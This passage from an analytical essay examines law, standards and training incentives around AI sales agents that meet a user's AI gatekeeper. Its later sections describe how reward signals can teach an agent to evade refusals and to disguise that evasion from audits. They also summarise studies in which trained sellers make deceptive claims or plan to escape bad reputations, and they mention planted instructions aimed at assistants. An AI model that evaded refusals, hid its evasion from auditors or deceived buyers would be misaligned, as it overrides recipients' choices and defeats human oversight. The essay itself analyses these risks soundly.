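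### Objecting by machine under the GDPR

European data-protection law gives Ana a stronger position. Under Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person may object at any time to the use of her personal data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop using it for that purpose. For most other uses, a company can continue despite an objection if it shows compelling grounds. It can't do so for direct marketing, so the vendor's reasons, including the quality of its software, are excluded rather than weighed, in the terms of the earlier argument.

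The objection also applies across channels. A vendor that has received it can't look up Ana's private address or phone number and try again, because that would be another use of her data for marketing. Of the existing rules, this one comes closest to forbidding an honest bypass.

The right also applies to Ana's work email address, because an address that contains her name is personal data. A shared address, such as the accounts department's, usually isn't. National laws under the EU's ePrivacy Directive determine whether the vendor may send a first email without consent, and many of them protect companies less than individuals.

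Article 21 also lets people object online "by automated means using technical specifications". The drafters were thinking of browser settings like Do Not Track, but the regulation doesn't name a specification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring websites to accept machine-readable objections to direct marketing. A free-form email from an AI assistant isn't a standard signal, but the GDPR doesn't prescribe any form for an objection. If Ana has told her assistant to object for her, the vendor would have a hard time arguing that she hasn't objected, though it may ask for confirmation if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing.

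The wording could matter more. The vendor might claim that "Ana is not taking meetings with new suppliers" applies to meetings but not to brochures. An assistant could rule out that reading by adding that Ana objects to the use of her data for direct marketing.

California privacy law similarly lets consumers authorise another person to opt out of the sale of their data for them. But the opt-out covers only the sale of Ana's data, and the vendor can write to her without selling it.

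### American rules on email and AI voices

The main American law on marketing email, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, lets a company email people who never asked to hear from it. Each email must include a working way to opt out, and the company must honour each request within ten business days. The act bans deceptive subject lines and false or misleading headers, the part of an email that shows who sent it. It has no exemption for business-to-business email, so it applies to the vendor's messages to Ana.

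One passage of the act refers to gatekeepers almost directly. It treats a misleading header as material if the header makes it harder for recipients, law enforcement or "an Internet access service processing the message on behalf of a recipient" to identify or respond to the sender. Congress thus recognised that a sender can do wrong by deceiving software before anybody reads the message. The description fits a mail provider's spam filter well, but it may not cover an assistant that Ana bought separately, because the assistant doesn't give her access to the internet or to her mail.

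The protection has two large gaps. First, the act treats each of a person's email addresses as a separate recipient. If Ana opts out at work, the vendor may still write to her private address. Second, a header can be accurate and still help a sender get past a filter. In *Kleffman v. Vonage Holdings* (2010), a man complained that a phone company's marketers had sent him 11 advertisements from 11 different domain names, most of them nonsensical, so that spam filters wouldn't recognise that they came from one source. The Supreme Court of California held that this did not violate the state's ban on misrepresented headers, even assuming the purpose was to bypass filters, because the domain names were real and traceable and none of the emails misrepresented where it came from.

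The marketers' conduct was evasion under the disclosure test. But the statute applied only if an individual message contained a false statement, and none did.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids calling a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person has agreed beforehand. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. An AI sales agent therefore needs Ana's consent to call her mobile, even about business. The corresponding rule for landlines covers home phones, so her desk phone is again less protected. Any artificial-voice message must still state at the start who is responsible for the call. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI.

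Since April 2025, FCC rules have let people withdraw consent to automated calls in any reasonable way that makes the wish clear. Callers may not require one particular method, and they must comply within ten business days. A broader rule would make one withdrawal also stop a company's automated calls on unrelated subjects. That rule has met more resistance, and in January 2026 the FCC postponed it to 31 January 2027.

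The rules don't specify whether software may withdraw consent for its user. The preset reply on Google's phones, which asks the caller to remove the number, seems to qualify when Ana picks it herself. The argument is nearly as strong when an assistant says the same thing on standing instructions, but a caller could dispute that the request came from "the called party". Courts will have considerable freedom to decide, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts needn't follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 act. Judges have since disagreed about whether some of the act's do-not-call protections extend to text messages.

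### Signals that rely on cooperation

Since 1994, website owners have been able to turn software away by publishing a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers should stay out of. Crawlers are programs that fetch pages automatically, for example for a search engine. A crawler looks for the rules addressed to its own name, and where two rules conflict it follows the more specific one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formalised the system in 2022.

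In its standard, the IETF asks crawlers to honour the file but warns that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a site that wants to keep someone out needs a password or a block. If the file doesn't exist, a crawler may fetch anything, but if a server error makes the file unreachable, the crawler must assume that everything is off limits. The standard thus distinguishes an owner who has stated no preference from one whose preference the crawler can't currently read. A sales agent could use the same distinction when an assistant returns an error instead of an answer.

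Robots.txt covers which pages a program may fetch, but not how it may use them. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences to fill that gap. Its drafts define a small vocabulary that publishers can use to say, for instance, that they don't want a page used to train AI models. They can put the statement in robots.txt or send it with the page. The group's charter excludes technical enforcement, so whether a company complies depends on its goodwill, its contracts and the law where it operates.

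A law can later make such a signal legally binding, as some states have done for Global Privacy Control. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to having their crawlers follow robots.txt. Nothing comparable exists for messages to people. Ana could publish a file listing the subjects she will hear about and where to appeal, but no standard obliges sales agents to look for it.

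### OpenAI's rules for a sender agent

Where the law leaves the sales agent free to choose, its behaviour depends partly on the company that trained the underlying model. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company intends its models to behave, ranks instructions by source in a chain of command. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's fundamental rules come first, followed by its other instructions, those of the developer who built the application, and those of the user (OpenAI, 2025). The vendor would be a developer or a user. An email from Ana's assistant would reach the sales agent as tool output, and tool outputs and quoted text have "no authority by default".

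If Ana's assistant writes "do not contact Ana again", the sales agent should therefore treat the sentence as information, not as an order. If the agent obeyed everything it read, anyone who wrote to it could control it. A competitor could, for example, email it an instruction to give away the vendor's price list. The rule also protects Ana, because her assistant should assess the vendor's pitch rather than obey it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the correct response is to classify a comment advertising a cryptocurrency as spam, even though the comment assures language models that it is "definitely not spam".

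The assistant has no authority to set the agent's goals, but the agent still has to take account of the facts, and the assistant's refusal shows that a third party doesn't want what the agent is about to do. Similarly, a taxi driver takes directions from the passenger but has every reason to brake if someone on the pavement shouts that a child is in the road.

Under the October 2025 version, that information could affect a model's behaviour in several ways. Models were to consider the plausible preferences of third parties when interpreting instructions, and to prefer methods that caused little disruption to users and "non-users". They also had to obey the law, so an agent that receives an opt-out under CAN-SPAM has to respect it. A vendor can also give refusals authority by telling its agent to honour them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that some relevant tool outputs may carry implicit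 authority if this matches the user's intent, and a law-abiding vendor presumably intends its agent to process opt-outs.

An example about privacy is closer to evasion. A user wants to contact a company's employees about a partnership and asks for their emails, home addresses and other personal details. OpenAI wants the model to withhold the private details and suggest an appropriate way to start the conversation. Its example of a violation is a model that guesses employees' email addresses and sends test messages to see which ones bounce. A sales agent that searched for Ana's private address after a refusal would be doing something similar.

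The rules are less clear if the vendor explicitly orders its agent to keep trying. The same version allowed models to refuse a request only when the chain of command required it. It prohibited deception by agents unless applicable instructions explicitly authorised it, so a vendor could authorise some deception, subject to the law and OpenAI's higher rules. It also barred models from acting as enforcers of morality. That would stop an agent from reporting its vendor to the authorities on Ana's behalf, but declining to trick her assistant isn't enforcement.

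On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one value, minimising harm, now includes "accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions". Another, care, includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected" and following relevant social and professional norms.

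This is more useful to Ana than the goal OpenAI stated in 2025 of preventing "serious harm to users or others". An unwanted sales email is hardly a serious harm, but it has a foreseeable consequence for someone the agent's action affects. A professional norm against tricking receptionists would also count in her favour. Another of the values, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves. OpenAI seems to have mostly its models' users in mind, but evading Ana's assistant would weaken her ability to choose.

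Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command essentially unchanged from the previous version. OpenAI also kept its commitment not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. But it moved the section on side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, where users and developers can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he relays an AI model's view that it changes little in practice. It could matter for Ana if her protection depended on the agent's duty to limit disruption to outsiders and the vendor could override that duty.

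The new version also states that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. In context, this appears to concern restrictions on the model's own conduct. The assistant's refusal becomes one of those only if a higher-level instruction or rule adopts it. Otherwise, the provision doesn't seem to cover the sales agent that sends a pitch through Ben, although its wording appears to fit that case.

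Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A polite, lawful sales agent with orders to persist is a difficult case. Even if the document gave a clear answer, OpenAI's models might not follow it, since OpenAI acknowledges that they "do not yet fully reflect" the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

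### Where the rules run out

None of these rules explicitly mentions evading a private AI assistant. The table lists some of the tactics discussed earlier, each with the rule that comes closest to forbidding it.

| What the sales agent does | Closest rule | Where the rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| Disguises who sent an email | CAN-SPAM's ban on misleading headers | Mentions internet services that process mail for the recipient, but not assistants |
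| Spreads a mailing over many real domains | State and federal header rules | *Kleffman* found no violation of California's |
| Writes openly to Ana's private address | GDPR Article 21 | Requires an objection to marketing; an American opt-out covers one address |
| Rings from a new number after a refusal | Do-not-call rules | Mostly exempt calls to businesses |
| Plants instructions for the assistant | General laws on fraud and computer misuse | Depends on the harm and on how a court reads older terms |
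| Asks Ben to pass on the pitch | The lawyers' no-contact rule | Binds only lawyers |

These laws deal mostly with deception and much less with pressure and bypass. They are weakest on business contact, which matters because the vendor's agent sells to businesses. If Ana works in the United States, an honest agent could receive her assistant's refusal, find her private address and email her there without breaking any of the federal rules described here. In Europe, the same email could be unlawful if the assistant had worded its refusal as an objection.

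To close this gap, a rule would have to define when a program's refusal counts as its user's own and what a sender must do to find out. It would also have to cover deception of the assistant. CAN-SPAM is a starting point because it already prohibits using headers to mislead a mail provider that acts for the recipient. Legislators could extend that prohibition to the whole message and to any assistant that a person has appointed.

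## When a sender may go past a refusal

Ana's rule against new suppliers excludes the vendor's commercial reasons for contacting her, but not every possible reason. A refusal can fail to settle the matter if the gatekeeper had no authority to give it, if it was a mistake, or if something else outweighs it. The sender's response should depend on which of these applies. A competent assistant will usually correct a mistake once the sender points it out, but if the gatekeeper has no authority, whoever controls it may not want to correct anything.

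### Recalls, legal notices and messages Ana asked for

Suppose Ana has told her assistant to decline sales messages. The manufacturer of her office heater discovers that it can catch fire and tries to warn her, but the assistant declines the message because she bought the heater from a shop and has never dealt with the manufacturer. Ana didn't authorize this refusal, since her rule covered only sales, so the manufacturer may look for another way to warn her. If she had told the assistant to decline recalls too, she could accept the risk for herself, but her colleagues' safety would outweigh her refusal. The exception covers only the warning, so the manufacturer may not use it to advertise a newer heater.

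Suppose a former supplier sues Ana, and her assistant declines the court papers. Ana can't escape a lawsuit by refusing the papers herself, so she can't authorize her assistant to do it for her. The supplier still doesn't need to trick the assistant, because courts prescribe how to deliver legal papers and can approve another method if the usual one fails.

The vendor's case is simpler, because Ana's assistant mistakenly rejected a reply to a price enquiry she had sent through a web form. The vendor should tell the assistant when and how she asked. If that doesn't work, the vendor can use the other contact details she gave on the form, since she supplied them for this purpose, but it can't use them to pitch something else.

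### The AI receptionist

According to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, a stroke had left a patient in South Yorkshire, England, with fragmented speech, and Emma, the AI receptionist at her GP surgery (a family doctor's practice), couldn't understand her. She could hold the phone with only one hand and needed the speakerphone, which the software asked her not to use. She moved to another practice, and the surgery later withdrew the software. Corbeels (2026), in *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses*, traces the account to BBC reporting and an opinion piece in *Inc.* The woman was 71 and said she had tried five times. Corbeels cautions that the reporting doesn't establish how often such failures happen.

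Healthwatch Rotherham, the local patients' watchdog, found that Emma handles regional accents and speech impediments poorly. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a patient who gave up on booking an appointment. Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, responds that it trained the system on many accents, that callers can ask for a staff member at any time, and that more than 90 percent of patients report an improvement.

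When Emma, the GP surgery's automated phone system, can't understand a patient, it blocks her by mistake. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) explains that Emma only takes down requests, which staff then read and act on. The patient is the sender here and the surgery is the recipient. Because the surgery never decided to refuse her, she may go to the front desk or have someone else ring for her.

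Going around the software can still be unfair to other patients. At one surgery, people who couldn't use Emma queued outside before eight and took the same-day appointments while callers were still answering its questions. The surgery then stopped taking same-day bookings in person, the only method that had worked for those people. The surgery has since turned Emma off.

Cellan-Jones's *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!* describes a London practice where patients learned to repeat "I don't want to speak to you" until Emma, the practice's AI, transferred them. The patients were arguably just meeting a condition, though the repetition looks like pressure, because surgeries choose how many times a caller must ask for a person. So many patients did this that the phone queues returned, and the practice decided to drop Emma.

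Surgeries have better remedies. They can keep a list of phone numbers whose calls always go straight to a person, and choose words that trigger an immediate transfer. But Healthwatch Doncaster found that almost no patients know about the list, and that some surgeries accept requests to join it only by email or online form. Ana's appeals channel would have a similar flaw if every appeal went back to the assistant that had made the mistake. Appeals should reach Ana herself, a person she has chosen, or at least a separate program.

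False blocks are also easy to miss. One patient in serious pain hung up after Emma repeatedly failed to understand her, and the surgery recorded her call as answered. NHS North East London (2026) tells practices they must run clinical safety checks on AI receptionists, but a check that relied on such records would miss cases like hers. Healthwatch Doncaster wants surgeries to count the people who give up.

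Ana could review a sample of the messages her assistant refused. If 9 percent of them were wanted, as in the earlier clinic example, a sample of 50 would contain four or five wanted messages. A random sample would rarely include a wanted cold pitch, so she should first check messages from senders who say she contacted them or already uses their products.

### A gatekeeper controlled by someone else

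Suppose an elderly man, Luis, lives with a relative who has taken over his phone and set its assistant to refuse calls from his friends. Luis never agreed to this, so a friend who gets past the refusals isn't overriding any decision of his.

Callers can't easily distinguish this from the arrangement Branwen's great-aunt made when she asked her daughter to screen her calls. A friend Luis used to ring every Sunday has some reason to worry. A sales agent has almost no evidence and stands to gain from suspecting the relative, so it should never act on that suspicion. Even for the friend, a secret message may be a bad idea, because the relative could find it and punish Luis for it. Police or social services can speak to Luis alone and find out whether he wanted the arrangement.

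### Political mail as a test of the provider's filter

An employer or mail provider may also use a filter for its own purposes. Pattison and colleagues cite *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which a former employee had emailed tens of thousands of Intel's staff. California's Supreme Court held that this was not trespass, because the emails had not damaged or impaired Intel's servers. Hamidi had evaded the company's attempts to block him, but he removed employees from his list when they asked.

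American political email offers more evidence about whether a provider's filter serves its users. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) examines Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo during the 2020 election. The researchers, at North Carolina State University, created 102 accounts, subscribed them to the mailing lists of 236 candidates, and collected 318,108 emails over five months.

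In the 66 accounts left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6 percent of Republican emails as spam and 8.2 percent of Democratic ones. Outlook marked 95.8 percent of Democratic emails as spam and 75.4 percent of Republican ones. Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails.

When Iqbal and colleagues compared emails of similar length, format or topic, Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points. But they couldn't match senders on how other recipients had reacted to their mail, which Gmail's filter takes into account. The gap might have come from the campaigns' mailing practices, Gmail's treatment of the parties, or both.

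The researchers used the other 36 accounts to test how the filters responded to users. Opening emails made little difference. In some accounts, the researchers moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox every five days. After five rounds, Gmail marked only 5.3 percent of Republican emails as spam and no Democratic ones. Outlook's spam rates fell by only 5 points for Democratic emails and 8.3 for Republican ones.

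These results are old, but they suggest a useful test. A filter that sorts Ana's mail badly at first but adjusts to her corrections is working for her. If it keeps rejecting mail that she has repeatedly retrieved, its refusals carry much less of her authority, even if it treats both parties equally.

The dispute resumed in 2025, when Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, complained that Gmail was marking as spam emails that linked to WinRed, the party's fundraising platform. Townhall, a conservative outlet, reported that the firm had sent emails that were identical except for the donation link. The version linking to WinRed reportedly went to spam, while the one linking to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent, reached the inbox. The FTC's chairman wrote to Google demanding an explanation. Google said its filters "are not politically biased" and apply signals such as users' spam reports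 equally to all senders.

Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025) reports that experts who track spam blamed WinRed's increasingly spam-like sending methods. In late July, emails with WinRed links hit spam traps about four times as often as ActBlue mail, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations*. A spam trap is an address that no real person uses, so mail sent there suggests that the sender didn't get its recipients' consent. These reports are compatible with Targeted Victory's result, because the firm changed the link and links have reputations too. But a campaign that used WinRed responsibly could still have had its mail wrongly blocked because of other campaigns' behaviour.

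Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports that in September 2025 Google stopped using a popular spam blocklist that had wrongly flagged emails. He also describes a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, which found that first-time donations through WinRed fell 75 percent below normal that summer across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. A drop at all three providers suggests a shared cause rather than a political decision by Google. The study's estimate of $117 million in lost donations is about $823 per missing first-time donation, so it probably depends heavily on assumptions about how much people would have given.

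In March 2026, Townhall's *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement* reported a further complaint, based on test accounts that engaged equally with all content. That method still doesn't control for how millions of other users had responded to the same senders.

In 2025 Republican Senate fundraisers raised a similar objection to an iPhone setting that puts texts from unknown senders in a separate folder. The setting sorts texts by whether the phone's owner knows the sender, regardless of party, so it is more like Ana's rule than a spam filter that estimates which messages are unwanted.

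Google has twice responded to the complaints about email with a programme for political senders. The first ran from September 2022 to January 2023. According to Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022), the proposal was for Gmail to rely on recipients' direct feedback instead of its standard spam detection. A sender's mail would keep coming unless the user opted out.

The second programme began on 8 September 2026. Campaigns must register with an election authority, pass identity checks and keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent over 14 days (Greenwood, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, 2026). The Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington calls the programme a "VIP lane" for campaigns (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails*, 2026). Google says it connects people with emails they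 want and keeps them in control of their inboxes. "Bypass" in Greenwood's title may overstate the change, since Google doesn't promise to deliver every message to the Primary inbox (CaptainDNS, *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails*).

Confirming that a campaign is genuine doesn't show that Ana wants its mail. A campaign could also send a million emails and receive nearly 3,000 complaints without exceeding the limit. Spam Resource's *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026) calls the requirements solid on paper but warns that loopholes or lax enforcement could bring a surge of unwanted mail.

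None of this shows that the providers ran their filters for their own benefit. A federal court dismissed the Republican National Committee's 2022 lawsuit against Google, and the Federal Election Commission dismissed a separate complaint. The Washington Examiner's article makes the stronger objection that a few companies have great power over political communication and answer to almost nobody for it. That is a good argument for outside audits and a proper appeals process. Meanwhile, a campaign can publish its own tests of the filter or ask supporters to mark its mail as wanted. If it disguised its mail to beat the filter, it would also reach people who were glad the filter had stopped it.

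### Conditions for an exception

Any seller can persuade itself that its offer deserves an exception. In the earlier example, the accurate filter blocked 93,120 cold pitches, of which recipients wanted 20. Suppose a sales agent reviewed those pitches and made exceptions for the ones it judged wanted. Even if it recognised 90 percent of the wanted pitches and misjudged only 5 percent of the unwanted ones, it would make exceptions for 18 wanted pitches and 4,655 unwanted ones, so about 99.6 percent of its exceptions would be mistakes.

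A company's agent should therefore go past a refusal only if it meets five conditions:

1. The reason is one that Ana would accept, and not merely one that the vendor holds.
2. The agent has already appealed.
3. The message says who sent it and that her assistant refused it.
4. The agent makes only one attempt.
5. A person at the vendor approves the attempt, and the vendor keeps a record of it.

The first condition is that Ana would agree her rule shouldn't have covered this message. Whether she would like the product is irrelevant. The vendor can't be trusted to judge this case by case, so it should decide in advance on a short list of acceptable reasons, such as a safety risk or a reply to her own request. It also helps to ask whether the vendor would send the message if it had nothing to gain. These limits will exclude some offers Ana would have been delighted to receive, but the vendor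 can still advertise those or mention them in an appeal.

Appealing to the assistant first gives it a chance to correct itself, and often makes going past it unnecessary. If the assistant doesn't answer, the vendor should wait as long as the danger allows, much as a debt collector must give a consumer's lawyer reasonable time to respond. If the assistant understands the reason and still refuses, its answer should stand unless the matter is outside its authority or other people are at risk.

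The third condition lets Ana judge the vendor's decision and correct her assistant if it was wrong. It also discourages abuse, since few salespeople would want to open with "your assistant declined this message". The message still bypasses the assistant, but disclosing the refusal and allowing only one attempt rule out concealment and pressure.

One message is enough to tell Ana what she needs to know. If she doesn't reply, the vendor should assume she has decided not to. A message that never arrived, for instance because the address was wrong, needn't count.

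Human approval makes someone answerable for the decision and slows the agent down. The approver should not earn commission on the result, because a salesperson might approve everything. The vendor or an outside auditor can use the record to check how many recipients agreed the message was justified. If most didn't, the vendor should narrow its list of acceptable reasons.

These conditions suit companies, but not someone trying to help Luis, who could put him in danger by appealing to the relative first.

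### A discount and a security flaw

Suppose the vendor's discount on its invoicing software expires tonight. The agent may mention the discount in an appeal to Ana's assistant, but if the assistant says no, the agent must stop. Ana's rule was meant to exclude this sort of offer, so the discount fails the first condition, and human approval can't make up for that. The vendor also chose the deadline and could extend it to give her time. If urgency were a good enough reason to go past a refusal, vendors could create it whenever they liked. data4democracy's *Hook and Squeeze* quotes Democratic fundraising messages such as "Quadruple-match EXPIRES in 180 MINUTES!" and finds that these appeals work surprisingly well on some older donors.

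Now suppose Ana's company already uses the software, and the vendor discovers a flaw that exposes customers' bank details. Her assistant mistakes the vendor for a new supplier and rejects the warning. The vendor's agent should appeal, giving the company's account number and a description of the flaw that the assistant can check on the vendor's website. The assistant might still refuse, and it would have good reason to be suspicious, because criminals often send fake security warnings.

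In that case, a person at the vendor could approve one call to Ana or to whoever handles security at her company. The caller should say that the assistant refused the warning and explain how to confirm it independently, but should not ask for passwords or offer an upgrade. The risk to customers would justify the call even if the assistant had understood the warning and still said no.

The case is harder if a rival supplier discovers the flaw. Ana would want to know, but the rival would also benefit from frightening her away from her supplier. The rival should first report the flaw privately to the company that makes the software, which can fix it and warn every customer. If that company does nothing, the rival could approach Ana under the same conditions, without mentioning its own product.

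## How sales objectives and training signals produce or prevent evasion

A vendor can write exact rules for when its sales agent may go past a refusal, but the agent may still break them. Its behaviour depends heavily on its training signal, which is any score, label or feedback that changes how it acts. Replies, meetings and sales are easy to count, so they are the obvious things to reward.

### How a refusal comes to count as a failure

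In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that scored above average and less likely to repeat the others. Suppose the vendor gives its agent 1 point for a meeting and 0 for any other result. After Ana's assistant declines, the agent tries eight responses. In seven, it stops or appeals unsuccessfully, and scores 0. In the eighth, it writes from an address the assistant doesn't recognise, gets a meeting and scores 1.

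The average score is 1/8. The evasive attempt scored 7/8 above it, so training reinforces it. The other seven scored 1/8 below it, so training makes them less likely, including the ones in which the agent accepted Ana's answer. This can happen without anyone at the vendor intending it or even thinking of it. A vendor that never trains a model can get the same effect by testing several sets of instructions and keeping whichever books the most meetings.

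This scoring treats a refusal the same as an unopened email. It also gives a successful appeal the same score as a successful evasion, so training can preserve honest methods. But the agent learns whichever method works more often, and against a weak gatekeeper that may be evasion.

Reinforcement learning can teach a seller tactics that nobody specified. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to bargain with several simulated buyers at once over interchangeable products. They based its reward on its final profit and set no rules about tactics. The model learned to work out which buyer would pay most for which product, which is ordinary good selling. It had little opportunity to learn evasion because the simulation gave it one channel to each buyer and limited its messages. An agent with many addresses and no message limit would have more opportunity to learn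 it.

Training a model on examples of good salesmanship can also leave out how to accept a refusal. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Salesman*, trained a telemarketing model to reason its way to the replies in a set of reference sales dialogues. They graded it on six skills, which included handling objections but not accepting a refusal. During calls, the model also drew on a library of strategies taken from successful past conversations. Calls that ended with the salesperson accepting a "no" presumably didn't count as successes, so the library would have contained little about how to do that.

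Human salespeople have a reason to give up that software mostly lacks, because their time is limited. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025) studied 11,627 calls in which a European telecoms company offered electricity contracts to its mobile customers. About 5.5 percent ended in a sale, and the average call lasted 195 seconds. By the study's formula, each extra minute on a call therefore meant giving up about 1.7 percent of a sale, because the salesperson could have spent that minute on someone else. By contrast, if another automated email costs the vendor a tenth of a cent and a sale is worth $200, sending it is profitable whenever the chance that it leads to a sale is better than 1 in 200,000.

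### How large a penalty has to be

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's score when an audit catches it evading a gatekeeper. Suppose 0.5 percent of evasions lead to a sale, and each sale is worth $200. An evasion is then worth 0.005 × $200, or $1, on average. If audits catch 10 percent of evasions, a penalty of F lowers the agent's score by an average of 0.1 × F per evasion, so F must exceed $10 for evasion to score worse than stopping.

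To make evasion unprofitable on average, the penalty must exceed the sale rate times the value of a sale, divided by the share of evasions caught. If an evasion is worth $1 on average and audits catch 1 percent of evasions, the penalty must exceed $100. If the product is ten times as profitable, the penalty must exceed $1,000.

This calculation assumes that audits catch every kind of evasion equally often. Suppose instead that they catch 10 percent of open evasions, such as an honest email to Ana's private address, but only 2 percent of disguised ones. With a penalty of $15, which looks more than high enough, the average scores are as follows.

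| After the refusal, the agent | Average sales value | Chance of being caught | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | $0 | None | $0 |
| Evades openly | $1 | 10% | −$0.50 |
| Evades and disguises it | $1 | 2% | +$0.70 |

The penalty makes open evasion unprofitable but leaves disguised evasion as the best option, so training moves the agent towards concealment. If every open evasion became a disguised one, audits would catch 2 in 100 instead of 10. The vendor might then report an 80 percent improvement even though its agent was evading just as often. The penalty would have to exceed $50 to deter disguised evasion as well.

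Improving detection is safer than increasing the penalty, and it is easier during training than afterwards. A developer that trains its agent against simulated gatekeepers can keep a complete log of what the agent sent and to whom. But a grader still has to recognise evasion in the log, and training rewards any evasion the grader misses.

### *Moloch's Bargain*

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win customers also makes it less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and product descriptions from Amazon's electronics category. The models had to write a one-paragraph sales pitch while "staying true to the provided description". GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who read two pitches and chose which product to buy.

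El and Zou compared two ways of training a model to write sales pitches. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote two pitches for a product and then trained on the one most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. Each method used 1,024 products for training and 1,024 others for testing.

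To measure dishonesty, the researchers used GPT-4o to flag pitches involving conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 pitches they checked. The table shows how often customers preferred the trained model to the untrained one, in percentage points above 50%, and the share of pitches GPT-4o flagged.

| Model and method | Sales gain | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative rise |
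|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from text feedback. With text feedback, the share of flagged pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more in every thousand.

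That rise is also small compared with the variation in the measurement. El and Zou ran the check three times. Two runs flagged 2.54 percent of pitches for both the untrained Llama and the version trained with text feedback, so the whole difference comes from the third run. Qwen's results pose a different problem, because its pitches became more deceptive while its sales barely improved.

A second set of simulated customers, defined by age, income and similar traits, gives stronger evidence. With these customers, the share of Llama's pitches that were flagged rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent under text feedback, and every run after training had a higher share than every run before it. Across both sets of customers, both models and both methods, the average share rose in all eight comparisons. Training therefore seems to have a real but small effect on sales pitches.

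In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned the case's "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described the case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned.

El and Zou also checked whether people preferred the trained model's writing. Participants compared Llama's descriptions of 49 products from before and after text-feedback training. They chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the simulated result. The statistical test treats these choices as independent, though 38 people made them, so it somewhat overstates the certainty. GPT-4o would have flagged only one or two of the 49 pitches as deceptive, at a rate of 2.6 percent, so most of the preference must have come from something other than deception that GPT-4o could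 detect, such as livelier writing.

The effects were larger but less consistent in models that El and Zou trained to win votes or social media engagement. After training with text feedback, 4.79 percent of Qwen's social media posts contained invented figures, up from 1.66 percent, while Llama's rate fell.

The experiment measured deception in pitches, not evasion of gatekeepers. Its customers chose between two products, and none of them refused to hear from a seller. Applying the result to Ana's assistant assumes that training on customers' responses can strengthen evasion as it strengthened false claims. This can happen only if the agent sometimes tries evasion during training, the evasion sometimes works, and nothing else in the score outweighs the gain. Training on replies from real inboxes could easily meet those conditions, but training against a simulated gatekeeper that never gives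 way would not, because evasion would never work.

El and Zou expect more purchases to go through AI assistants that read pitches for their users. They point out that simulated customers are more like these assistants than like people, so training in simulation should transfer well. A vendor could train its agent against the model that Ana's assistant runs on.

### Sellers in simulated markets

Several studies have since used existing models as sellers in simulated markets, without further training. They show how the models behave when their instructions reward selling, and any training would start from that behavior.

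In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o sellers that their sole objective was to maximise profit. An honest sale of a high-quality product earned $4, while passing off a low-quality product as a good one earned $6. The only penalty was a bad rating. When the researchers questioned the sellers, all of them described plans to exploit the end of the game, when ratings would no longer matter. About 63 percent planned to escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity, much as a vendor might register a new domain.

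However, the sellers lied less than their incentives encouraged. Buyers bought everything on offer regardless of seller ratings, so a seller that cared only about profit would have lied every time, but only about 13 percent of sales were deceptive. Something in GPT-4o's training apparently restrained it. A vendor that trains a model further on sales alone could weaken that restraint.

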